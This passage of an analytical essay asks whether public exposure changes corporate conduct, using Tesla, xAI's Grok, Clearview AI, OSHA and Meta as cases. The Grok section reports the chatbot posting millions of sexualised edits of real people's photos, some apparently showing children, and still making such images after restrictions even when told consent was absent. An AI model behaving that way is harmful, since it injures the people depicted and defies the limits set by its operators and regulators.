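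NHTSA is also investigating the timing of Tesla's reports. In a letter to Tesla dated 10 October 2025, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, the agency noted that many reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A year later, the company was still under investigation over its crash reporting, according to Electrek.

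Tesla isn't a shameless actor in the sense used here, because although it defends its secrecy openly, it still hides the conduct itself. It told a court that disclosure would cost it money, so requiring the crash narratives to be published would probably affect its behaviour.

Cruise and Tesla fared differently largely because Cruise misled officials whose permission it needed, while Tesla has withheld its crash narratives from the public with the regulator's agreement. California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road at once. Tesla needs no comparable permit to sell driver assistance, because the human driver remains legally responsible. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also have AI developers report serious incidents to authorities rather than to the public, so a developer could comply fully without outsiders learning what happened.

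## Grok and the sexualised images of January 2026

At the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was altering photographs at the request of users on X and posting the results publicly from its own account there. Elon Musk controls both xAI and X. Within two weeks Grok had posted roughly two to three million sexualised pictures, mostly of women, including some that appeared to show children. Outsiders could see this without an investigation, knew who was responsible and were appalled. It was less clear whether anyone could impose a consequence that X and xAI wanted to avoid.

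### From launch to restriction

Grok's editing feature appeared on X on 29 December 2025. Users could change photographs of real people with a short typed request, even if those people had no part in the conversation. Many used it to undress women in photographs, and Musk reposted some of the bikini pictures. In X's first public response, at the start of January, its Safety account warned users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026).

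*Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that India sent X a formal notice demanding that it stop the spread of sexually explicit AI content, and that French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X met the deadline (Ofcom, 2026), and on the same Friday it limited the image feature to paying users.

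Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the weekend of 10–11 January. On Monday 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had broken the Online Safety Act, the British law on illegal and harmful content. Two days later, X announced restrictions meant to stop the Grok account from making any intimate images of people. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" and kept the investigation open.

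### How many images there were

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X in the 11 days after the feature appeared. CCDH used AI-assisted analysis to sort a sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these, or 65 per cent, were sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives an estimate of about three million. The same method gives an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children.

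If the sample was random, the sampling error in the 65 per cent figure is less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Chance could have shifted that total by 4,000 or 5,000 in either direction. Sorting mistakes could matter more, since software can misjudge a young adult's age or whether a picture is sexualised.

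According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The estimated three million sexualised images could therefore include adults' altered pictures of themselves, and the number of illegal images is unknown. Some later accounts blur the difference between sexualised and illegal images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure was an estimate of what pictures appeared to show, not a minimum count of crimes.

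The New York Times (2026) made its own, more conservative count.

| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days | 9 days |
| Images posted by Grok | About 4.6 million | About 4.4 million, judging by its percentage |
| Who is shown | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Number sexualised | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The two counts are closer than their totals make them appear. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the images in CCDH's estimate showed women, which is not far above the minimum in the other count. Both organisations published their counts on 22 January, after X had restricted the feature.

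### How Musk and his companies answered

X and xAI responded inconsistently. When journalists asked xAI about the images, it replied "Legacy Media Lies", the same reply it gave about the AI Safety Index. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* reports that Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech. Meanwhile, X blamed users, answered Ofcom's letter on time and restricted the feature twice.

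There is a serious free speech argument against blocking X in the UK, although Musk left most of it out of his accusation. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block the site, which would cut off millions of people who had never used the editing feature, along with the journalists and politicians who use X to reach them. Ofcom said in February that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it was unlikely to seek blocks routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression.

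People have long mocked the powerful with rude pictures, and adults may want revealing pictures of themselves. A filter strict enough to stop every abusive edit would also block some of these. CCDH did not check for consent, so nobody knows how many of the three million pictures were harmless. Someone who values free expression could therefore reasonably prefer punishing people who misuse the tool to imposing such a filter, which is roughly what X proposed in its warning.

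But punishing users would have been slow when Grok was posting an estimated 190 sexualised images a minute. Grok also made and published the pictures itself, so they were not only the speech of X's users. British law already prohibited sharing intimate images of people without their consent, and Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to remove. Daisy Dixon, whom users had repeatedly undressed with Grok, told the BBC that talk of censorship "just deflects from the issue at hand", in a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The free speech case against blocking all of X is strong, but Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok rather than X, and free speech is a much weaker reason to have let Grok go on undressing strangers.

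Musk's reposts come closest to shamelessness as defined earlier. He publicly showed that he found the bikini pictures entertaining, and for the first week and a half nothing on X stopped people from making more. But joking about bikinis is different from accepting that Grok was undressing people against their will or producing sexualised pictures of children, and Musk did not defend the worst of what critics had found.

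The other responses fit the definition less well. The response "Legacy Media Lies" again contains no admission. The charge of censorship is a counter-accusation, much like Cuba's against its critics, and leaves open whether the pictures were wrong. In its warning, X accepted that making illegal images is wrong but blamed users. After 9 January, X's conduct as a whole no longer fits the definition, because X had begun to correct it, though incompletely.

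The companies may also have stood to gain from the controversy. Vergnolle links to a report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That is only a suspicion, but a higher valuation would be a clear example of a gain from defiance. xAI had also advertised a "spicy" mode for making videos, so it was partly selling a reputation for having few limits.

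### What made X act

The news coverage and the official pressure grew over the same days, so their effects are hard to separate. It still helps to compare each change with the events that came before it.

| Change by X | Publicity beforehand | Official action beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January: only paying users can use the image feature | About a week of complaints and news reports | Indian notice; Ofcom's contact on 5 January, with a deadline of 9 January |
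| 14 January: restrictions on intimate images of people | Nearly two weeks of coverage, by then worldwide | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; Ofcom's formal investigation on 12 January |
| By 14 October: pornography consistently hidden from accounts without an age check | The Grok coverage concerned a different problem | Ofcom raised the fault with X during its investigation |

The estimates of two to three million images can't have caused either January change, because they appeared eight days after the second one. xAI's failing grade in the AI Safety Index can't have caused the changes either, because it came in July.

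The early complaints and news stories may have prompted X's limits, but the dates fit official pressure better. X imposed its first limit on the day Ofcom's deadline expired. It imposed the stricter one two days after Ofcom had opened an investigation, and shortly after two countries had blocked Grok. The investigation could end in a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a platform.

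The first limit, a paywall, was also an odd response to embarrassment. A paywall reduces the number of users and gives the company a payment record for each, which may deter some abuse. But it also meant that the company was charging for a feature notorious for undressing women. A company concerned mainly about its reputation would probably have switched the feature off.

None of this is conclusive. Engineers need time to build a filter, and X may have begun work before Ofcom wrote to it. Coverage peaked in the same week as the legal threats, so X might have tightened the restrictions on 14 January even if no regulator had intervened.

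The pornography fault is a more useful example because publicity can't explain its repair. Ofcom found that some accounts could see adult material without proving the user's age. The fault arose only under particular conditions and had little to do with the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that X made immediate changes when Ofcom raised the fault. The repair was presumably cheap, but X made it in response to a regulator that was already investigating it, without a public campaign about the fault.

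xAI also offers Grok as a separate app, which gives a rougher comparison. After X's restrictions of 14 January, the app reportedly still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. British law covers material that users share with each other, but generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic. The companies thus acted first on the version that Ofcom could reach. That version was also the one that posted its pictures in public, however, so a company worried only about its image would have started there too.

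Publicity may have done little to shame Musk, but it brought in regulators with the power to fine or block his companies. Ofcom opened its case after widespread reports about the images, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, had reported sexualised images of adults and children. Without such reports, Ofcom would have had little reason to set an urgent deadline in the first week of January.

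*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters tested Grok after the restrictions took effect and found that it would still make sexualised images of people, even when the user said that the person had not consented. Such tests can show that a restriction fails, but not how often, and Grok may well have been making far fewer of these images than in early January. The restrictions on new images also did not remove old ones. Particle.news reports CCDH's finding that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of minors remained accessible.

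### An earlier fine and an American ally

On 5 December 2025, only weeks before the scandal, the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X €120 million for reasons unrelated to images made by Grok. It imposed the fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists the Commission's three reasons. The first was that X's blue checkmark misled people about whose accounts X had verified, and the others concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data.

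X and Musk challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026. ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), a press release from a legal group supporting the challenge, calls the DSA "an online censorship law". Yet X also proposed changes to the practices behind the fine, and the Commission accepted them on 15 July. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the plan as an important step in the right direction.

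X was contesting the fine in public while agreeing to correct the problems that had led to it. The Commission had been investigating since December 2023, and two years of scrutiny had not resolved those problems, but X had an acceptable plan about seven months after the fine. This suggests that the penalty got X to act where criticism had not, though X might not carry out the plan and could still hope to recover the money in court.

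On 24 September the US Department of Justice applied to join the case on X's side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). It argued that the Commission was trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction, and warned of consequences for other US firms. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws to protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Both concerns are understandable. A state may want to protect its companies from foreign rules they had no part in making, but X serves people in Europe, and a platform could hardly follow only its home country's laws.

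X may have gained this support through its defiance, since the US government would have had no case to join if X had quietly paid the fine. But American officials objected to the DSA in general and might have backed any large American company that challenged it. The Department of Justice's application also defended X over the fine, not over the Grok images, which the United States and other countries had started investigating, according to the New York Times. The larger effect may be on the regulators. Vergnolle writes that they face intense American pressure to enforce the DSA less strictly, which could make the Commission more cautious in its case about Grok.

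### Where the investigations stand

Neither the British nor the European investigation of Grok on X had reached a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom's had been open for almost 11 months. Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information in January, and in February it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

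On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, including how it handles complaints. It set aside the duties to protect children from legal but harmful material, such as pornography, without making any finding on them. Illegal images of children remain within the investigation. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it decides. It had not yet issued one, was still gathering evidence, and hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

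X has been more accommodating on other matters. In May 2026 Ofcom accepted its commitments on illegal hate and terrorist content. In its first quarterly report, in October, X said it had met the agreed targets for reviewing users' reports of such content faster. Ofcom was still worried about how well X handled the material, so meeting the speed targets had not solved the problem. Still, X had accepted measurable obligations and reported on them to a regulator that could punish it.

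The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the main question as whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks themselves and to publish reports. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because it judged its controls adequate.

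The law requires these reports as a form of exposure, but the company decides what goes into them. X could leave out the feature most likely to embarrass it by treating Grok as a separate service. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system, and wants the Commission to rule that platforms may not leave out such services. A decision against X would at least make future omissions riskier. The Commission hasn't yet said whether it agrees.

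There were signs of weak safeguards inside xAI too. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An honest risk report might have revealed this before the editing feature appeared, and a warning then would have helped the people in the photographs more than any later condemnation.

### The European ban on nudification tools

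The scandal also exposed a gap in laws written mainly for platforms. On 2 December 2026, a new ban in the EU's AI Act took effect, aimed at the AI systems themselves. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show them in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

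The ban covers general chatbots that can edit photographs, as well as apps that advertise undressing as their purpose. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put an AI system on the European market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making this material, such as ways to detect abuse. This should make it harder for xAI to treat the standalone app differently from Grok on X, since both depend on an AI system that people in the EU can use.

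Many of the images in CCDH's estimate may still fall outside the ban, because a picture of a woman in a bikini can humiliate her without showing her intimate parts or any sexual act. Lawmakers had reason to limit the ban this way, since a ban on every sexualised picture would cover a great deal of lawful material. But a company could comply and still let people make some of the kinds of images Musk had found funny.

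Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new provision when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. That is fair, since another unenforced law would change little. But the ban has one practical advantage. The Commission can ask whether the system makes prohibited images and whether its safeguards are adequate, whereas under the DSA it has to show that X managed its risks badly, which involves arguing about reports and whether Grok is part of the platform.

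The first days of the ban showed that a prohibition does little without enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December. Sites that sell nudification have little reputation to protect, and bad publicity may even bring them customers. The Commission has therefore also turned to larger companies that such apps rely on to reach the public. According to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026), the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta on the day the ban took effect how they were keeping the apps off their platforms.

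## Clearview AI and customers who did not object

Some companies sell what their critics condemn, so bad publicity does not necessarily drive away their customers. Clearview AI, based in New York, sells searches of a huge database of faces, mainly to police. Hamilton (2026) described how the product works in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, an opinion for a federal appeals court. Clearview's software automatically copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into a set of numbers describing its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back the other pictures of that person in the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, politics and religion.

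### The exposure and Clearview's defence

Clearview operated in near secrecy until Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, received a tip in November 2019, according to WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*. Hill's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, published in The New York Times on 18 January 2020, revealed that Clearview had provided its app to hundreds of law enforcement agencies and licensed it to a handful of companies. Clearview claimed to have more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other sites. *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2020) quotes Hill's finding that the app's code could pair it with augmented-reality glasses, which might let a wearer identify everyone they saw.

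Hoan Ton-That, then the chief executive, replied that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, gives Clearview a right to collect public information. The company also emphasised its usefulness to the police. JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) quotes its stated mission, which includes helping to "combat crime and fraud" and protecting victims.

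Both parts of this defence have some merit. The trial judge in the case Hamilton reviewed noted that the database had helped solve crimes and exonerate wrongly accused people, and the objectors in that case could not name a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. But someone who posts a holiday picture for friends has hardly agreed to let strangers identify them by their face. The searches can also mislead police. After a Clearview match, officers in Fargo wrongly arrested a Tennessee woman who had never been to North Dakota.

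Clearview comes closer than xAI or Tesla to being a shameless actor. Once exposed, it admitted scraping the photographs, defended the practice and continued. It was less open about its customers. It first said it sold only to law enforcement, but its customer list, leaked in February 2020, showed that retailers and banks had used its software too. Clearview may also sincerely reject its critics' standard and believe that anyone may collect public photographs, but this is hard to test because it makes money from that principle.

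### How each audience reacted

Twitter told Clearview to stop scraping its photographs within days of the article, and Google, YouTube, Facebook and Venmo sent similar demands in early February 2020. Clearview kept collecting images, and by its own count its database grew from three billion to more than 10 billion in October 2021 and more than 70 billion in October 2026. A demand letter has little force unless the sender is willing to go to court. Apple had more direct power and disabled Clearview's iPhone app for breaking its developer rules, but police could still search the database through the web.

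Members of the public were alarmed, and many of them sued. More than 40 technology and civil rights organisations asked a federal privacy board to suspend the government's use of face recognition. But people who object to being in the database are not Clearview's customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere.

Investors kept funding Clearview, which initially raised $8.4 million, then another $8.6 million in 2020 and $30 million in 2021. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Use of Clearview AI's facial recognition app by law enforcement* records that one early backer, David Scalzo, had told the Times that technology "might lead to a dystopian future or something" but that nobody could ban it. A spokesperson valued the company at more than $100 million in October 2020, and lawyers in the later class action valued it at about $225 million in January 2024.

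Some police forces and their overseers objected. New Jersey's attorney general banned the state's police from using Clearview after appearing in one of its promotional videos, and the company left Canada in July 2020 while regulators there were investigating it. But other agencies signed up. Pipitone reports in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that Nashville's airport police began using it in May 2020, four months after Hill's article. American police ran more than a million Clearview searches in 2022 and about twice as many in 2023.

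The contracts have grown as well. In December 2019, the Texas Department of Public Safety signed a contract for $24,000 and the US Air Force signed one for $50,000. In September 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, signed one worth up to $9.2 million. Customs and Border Protection signed a one-year contract for $225,000 in February 2026. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations and had already been using the system for months.

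Customer numbers are harder to compare. The 2020 leak showed that 2,200 organisations in 27 countries had active accounts, but many of these were free trials. Clearview may also have lost unrecorded sales because of the publicity. Its database, funding and largest contracts still all grew after the exposure. The coverage probably served partly as an advertisement, because police departments learned from it that the product existed and was powerful.

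### Fines that nobody has collected

Privacy groups filed coordinated complaints against Clearview AI in five European countries in May 2021. The complaints relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the UK kept its own version of that law after leaving the EU. The regulators in all five countries ruled against Clearview, as did the Dutch regulator.

| Country | Date | Decision | Latest known position |
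|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million fine | Unpaid, no appeal |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million fine | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million fine | Unpaid, no appeal |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million fine | Unpaid, no appeal |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million penalty for not complying | Unpaid, no appeal |
| Austria | May 2023 | Order to erase the complainant's data; no fine | No appeal |
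| Netherlands | May 2024, announced that September | €30.5 million fine | Unpaid, no appeal |

The EU penalties total €95.7 million, nearly half of Clearview's estimated value. Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb reported that Clearview had challenged only the British decision and was ignoring the others. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* describes the case as a test of European enforcement that is going badly.

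Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it. After the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said the company had no place of business or customers in the EU. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) quotes him calling the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable".

The first of these claims is doubtful, because the GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in it, even if their customers are elsewhere. The complaint about due process is also weak, because Clearview never filed the objection it needed in order to appeal in the Netherlands. Mulcaire's point about enforcement is stronger. No treaty lets European regulators collect such fines in the United States, and Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU to seize.

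Even notifying Clearview of its fines has proved difficult. Greece tried to serve notice through its consulate in New York, but no one from the company came to collect it. Italy's regulator asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help, hoping an American judge might enforce its fine once Clearview had received formal notice, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

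A Greek official told Solomon that the maximum fine was "the strategy of name and shame" and that the authority didn't expect to get the money. DutchNews (2024) reported that the Dutch regulator didn't expect payment either. The fines were legal penalties, but without a way to collect them, they mainly served to expose Clearview, whose potential customers already knew what it did.

On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection violations crimes, so executives could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. The threat of prison could matter more to them than a fine the company can ignore. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and no charges appear to have followed by early December 2026. The Dutch regulator has also investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable.

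### The British appeal

Clearview did fight the British fine, and at first won. In October 2023 a tribunal held that the company's work for foreign police and security agencies was outside the scope of the GDPR. The regulator appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the regulator had jurisdiction. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) summarises the reasoning. States can claim an exemption for activities such as national security, but Clearview is a private company and cannot rely on its customers' exemption. The tribunal also held that automatically collecting and sorting pictures of people over time counts as monitoring, much as a security camera monitors a street even if nobody watches the recording.

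The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, argues that Clearview must lose if the court decides the first issue against it. Even if Clearview lost, it would not have to pay the fine at once, because the Upper Tribunal settled only jurisdiction and Clearview's original appeal would continue.

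Clearview told a British court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Ton-That had earlier said that it was impossible to delete French residents' data, because a photograph doesn't show where someone lives. If Clearview can't pick out British faces either, it might have to delete the entire database to comply. The argument is still surprising from a company that has ignored similar orders from France and Italy. Perhaps Clearview takes a British court more seriously, or was emphasising the stakes to win.

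### What an Illinois court changed

American law was more effective against Clearview. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, sued the company in Illinois in May 2020 under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The Act restricts companies from using people's face data without consent. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and courts can order a company to stop.

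The two sides settled in May 2022. The resulting court order permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties anywhere in the United States access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out of searches. Hamilton writes that since then "at the latest", its customers have included only federal and state agencies and their contractors. Private sales may have stopped before the settlement, but the lawsuit had been pending for two years, so legal pressure could still explain the change.

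Critics had objected to private sales since January 2020, but they could not punish Clearview for continuing. If Clearview breaks the terms, the ACLU can go back to court, an Illinois court can hold the company in contempt for breaking its order, and American courts can enforce penalties against a business in New York. When new state privacy laws required it, Clearview has since either extended its opt-out, as in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in the state. That fits the view that Clearview responds to laws it cannot escape, whatever it thinks of its critics.

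The exposure still mattered, because it led people to sue. But the settlement let Clearview keep its most important customers, the police. It gave up private buyers, who were probably worth less to it, and went on scraping. A company is much more likely to accept an order to drop a sideline than one that ends its main business.

### A settlement that depended on growth

A separate group of class actions, brought on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face data was in the database, ended in a settlement that put no new limits on Clearview's business. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so it offered the class a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the January 2024 valuation. Class members would be paid if Clearview went public or another company bought it. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue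 since the settlement's approval.

All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Two class members objected in court that the settlement tied people's compensation to the growth of the practice they were suing over. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented the two objectors, said the settlement effectively required people to endorse conduct they considered unlawful. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to change what Clearview does, because the company's owners would have kept 77 per cent of any gain from expanding the database and so had almost no reason to stop.

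The lawyers defended the settlement by arguing that the class might realistically have received nothing otherwise. The retired judge who mediated the talks said that Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions, so a trial might have bankrupted it before the class received any money. Some of the original representatives' lawyers had proposed accepting that risk, or giving up compensation in return for limits on the business. Bankruptcy might have stopped Clearview, but a buyer could have acquired the database.

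A district court approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court overturned the approval on 13 July 2026 because of how the settlement divided the money. Each person in Illinois would get ten shares, each person in California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. Nobody had represented the last group separately. The appeals court did not object to the stake or to the lack of new limits. The case went back to the district court, where the parties can negotiate again.

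### Reaching the buyers

The Dutch regulator could not collect its fine from Clearview, so it warned Dutch organisations that they could be fined for using the company's services. Unlike Clearview, these organisations have offices and bank accounts in the Netherlands. Police in Sweden and London were among those with Clearview accounts in early 2020, but the company now says it does not serve the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Regulators have probably helped to close those markets, but they haven't stopped Clearview from collecting the faces of people who live there.

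Federal agencies in the United States face no comparable threat, and they want what Clearview sells. Developers who bought facial-analysis software wanted it to work on every face, so an audit that found errors gave them a reason to switch suppliers. Hill's article gave police no such reason, because the enormous collection of strangers' faces makes the searches useful to them. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a new tool that could extend a face match into automated research on a person's background and associates. Privacy campaigners will probably find this more alarming than the original product, and investigators may find it more useful. As long as the agencies paying for the searches want them, people in the photographs will have to rely on courts and elected officials to limit them.

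## Companies outside AI: workplace safety and scam advertising

The police forces that buy Clearview's searches have little reason to object to how it built its database, but workers have a much better reason to object when their employer breaks safety rules. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces and fines employers, began issuing press releases about serious offenders. David Michaels, its head at the time, called this "regulation by shaming", according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*. The policy produced some of the strongest evidence from any industry that publicity can improve conduct. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a less encouraging case. Its internal documents show that staff compared revenue from scam advertising with the fines they expected.

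### What one press release was worth

OSHA issued a release when violations led to a fine of at least $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) used the $40,000 cutoff because comparing all the publicised employers with the others would be misleading, as the publicised ones had committed worse violations.

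An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the larger fine triggers a press release. If workplaces near the publicised employer then become safer than those near the other one, publicity is the most likely cause. The comparison would fail if inspectors often adjusted fines to trigger a release or to spare an employer from one. Johnson treats whether a fine falls just above or just below the threshold as close to random. IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* reports a sample of 150,000 inspections.

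Publicity about one workplace led others to comply substantially better with safety rules and to have fewer injuries. The fall in injuries is more reassuring than the better compliance, because an employer can do well at an inspection by fixing only what inspectors look for. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have to conduct 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did, partly because a release reaches many employers through the local paper while an inspector visits one workplace. JLC's *Study*, an article for the building trade, adds that nearby workplaces improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

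OSHA's press releases could not have replaced its inspections, however. Each release described violations that an inspector had documented and for which OSHA had already fined the employer heavily. Neighbouring employers might therefore have feared the fine more than the publicity, but Johnson's evidence suggests that they mainly wanted to avoid costly responses from their own workers. Workers who read that a nearby plant is dangerous may ask about conditions at their own, and they could demand higher pay, join a union or leave.

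That audience may be weaker now. In an interview with Johnson, the American Economic Association warns that declining unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. Johnson says workers at Starbucks and Google have used social media to publicise bad practices, but leaves the question of whether this could replace local news to future research.

### Why the neighbours improved

In a working paper with the same title, Johnson (2017) distinguishes specific deterrence, the effect on the firm OSHA names, from general deterrence, the effect on firms that want to avoid being named. Safety+Health reports that the named firm also improved, but the published study's main result concerns other workplaces.

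There is good reason to expect the release to affect the named employer less than its neighbours. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had all been inspected and fined nearly the same amount, so they already had reason to fix the problem, and the release could add only a little to that. Their neighbours had not been fined and could still avoid both the fine and the publicity by fixing problems before an inspector arrived. The Slovenian taxpayers who paid their debts before the government published its list did much the same. Each named employer also has many neighbours, so even a modest improvement at each of them adds up.

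An owner who doesn't care about bad press may still care if the best welders leave because of it. But this depends on workers who read the news and can put pressure on their employer, and on an agency that can inspect the workplace. The watchdogs that grade AI companies can issue press releases but have no right to inspect.

### Meta's figures on scam advertising

On 6 November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta's finance, safety, engineering and lobbying teams. The report was part of a series that later won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the stories.

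In late 2024 Meta projected that it would earn 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal online casinos and prohibited medical products. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

A November 2024 document gives a matching figure of $3.5 billion in revenue every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or public figure. Meta's staff thought this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Elsewhere they wrote that fines were certain and that they expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

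Meta banned suspicious advertisers only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged likely scammers more to win an ad auction. This should discourage some fraud, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that in tests, scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly. But Meta kept the surcharge, so it earned more from each suspected scam ad it still sold. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted advertisers to take action that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

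Stone also said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said that Meta had later found the true share to be lower. An internal estimate meant to catch anything suspicious could plausibly be too high, but Stone declined to give the corrected figure. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

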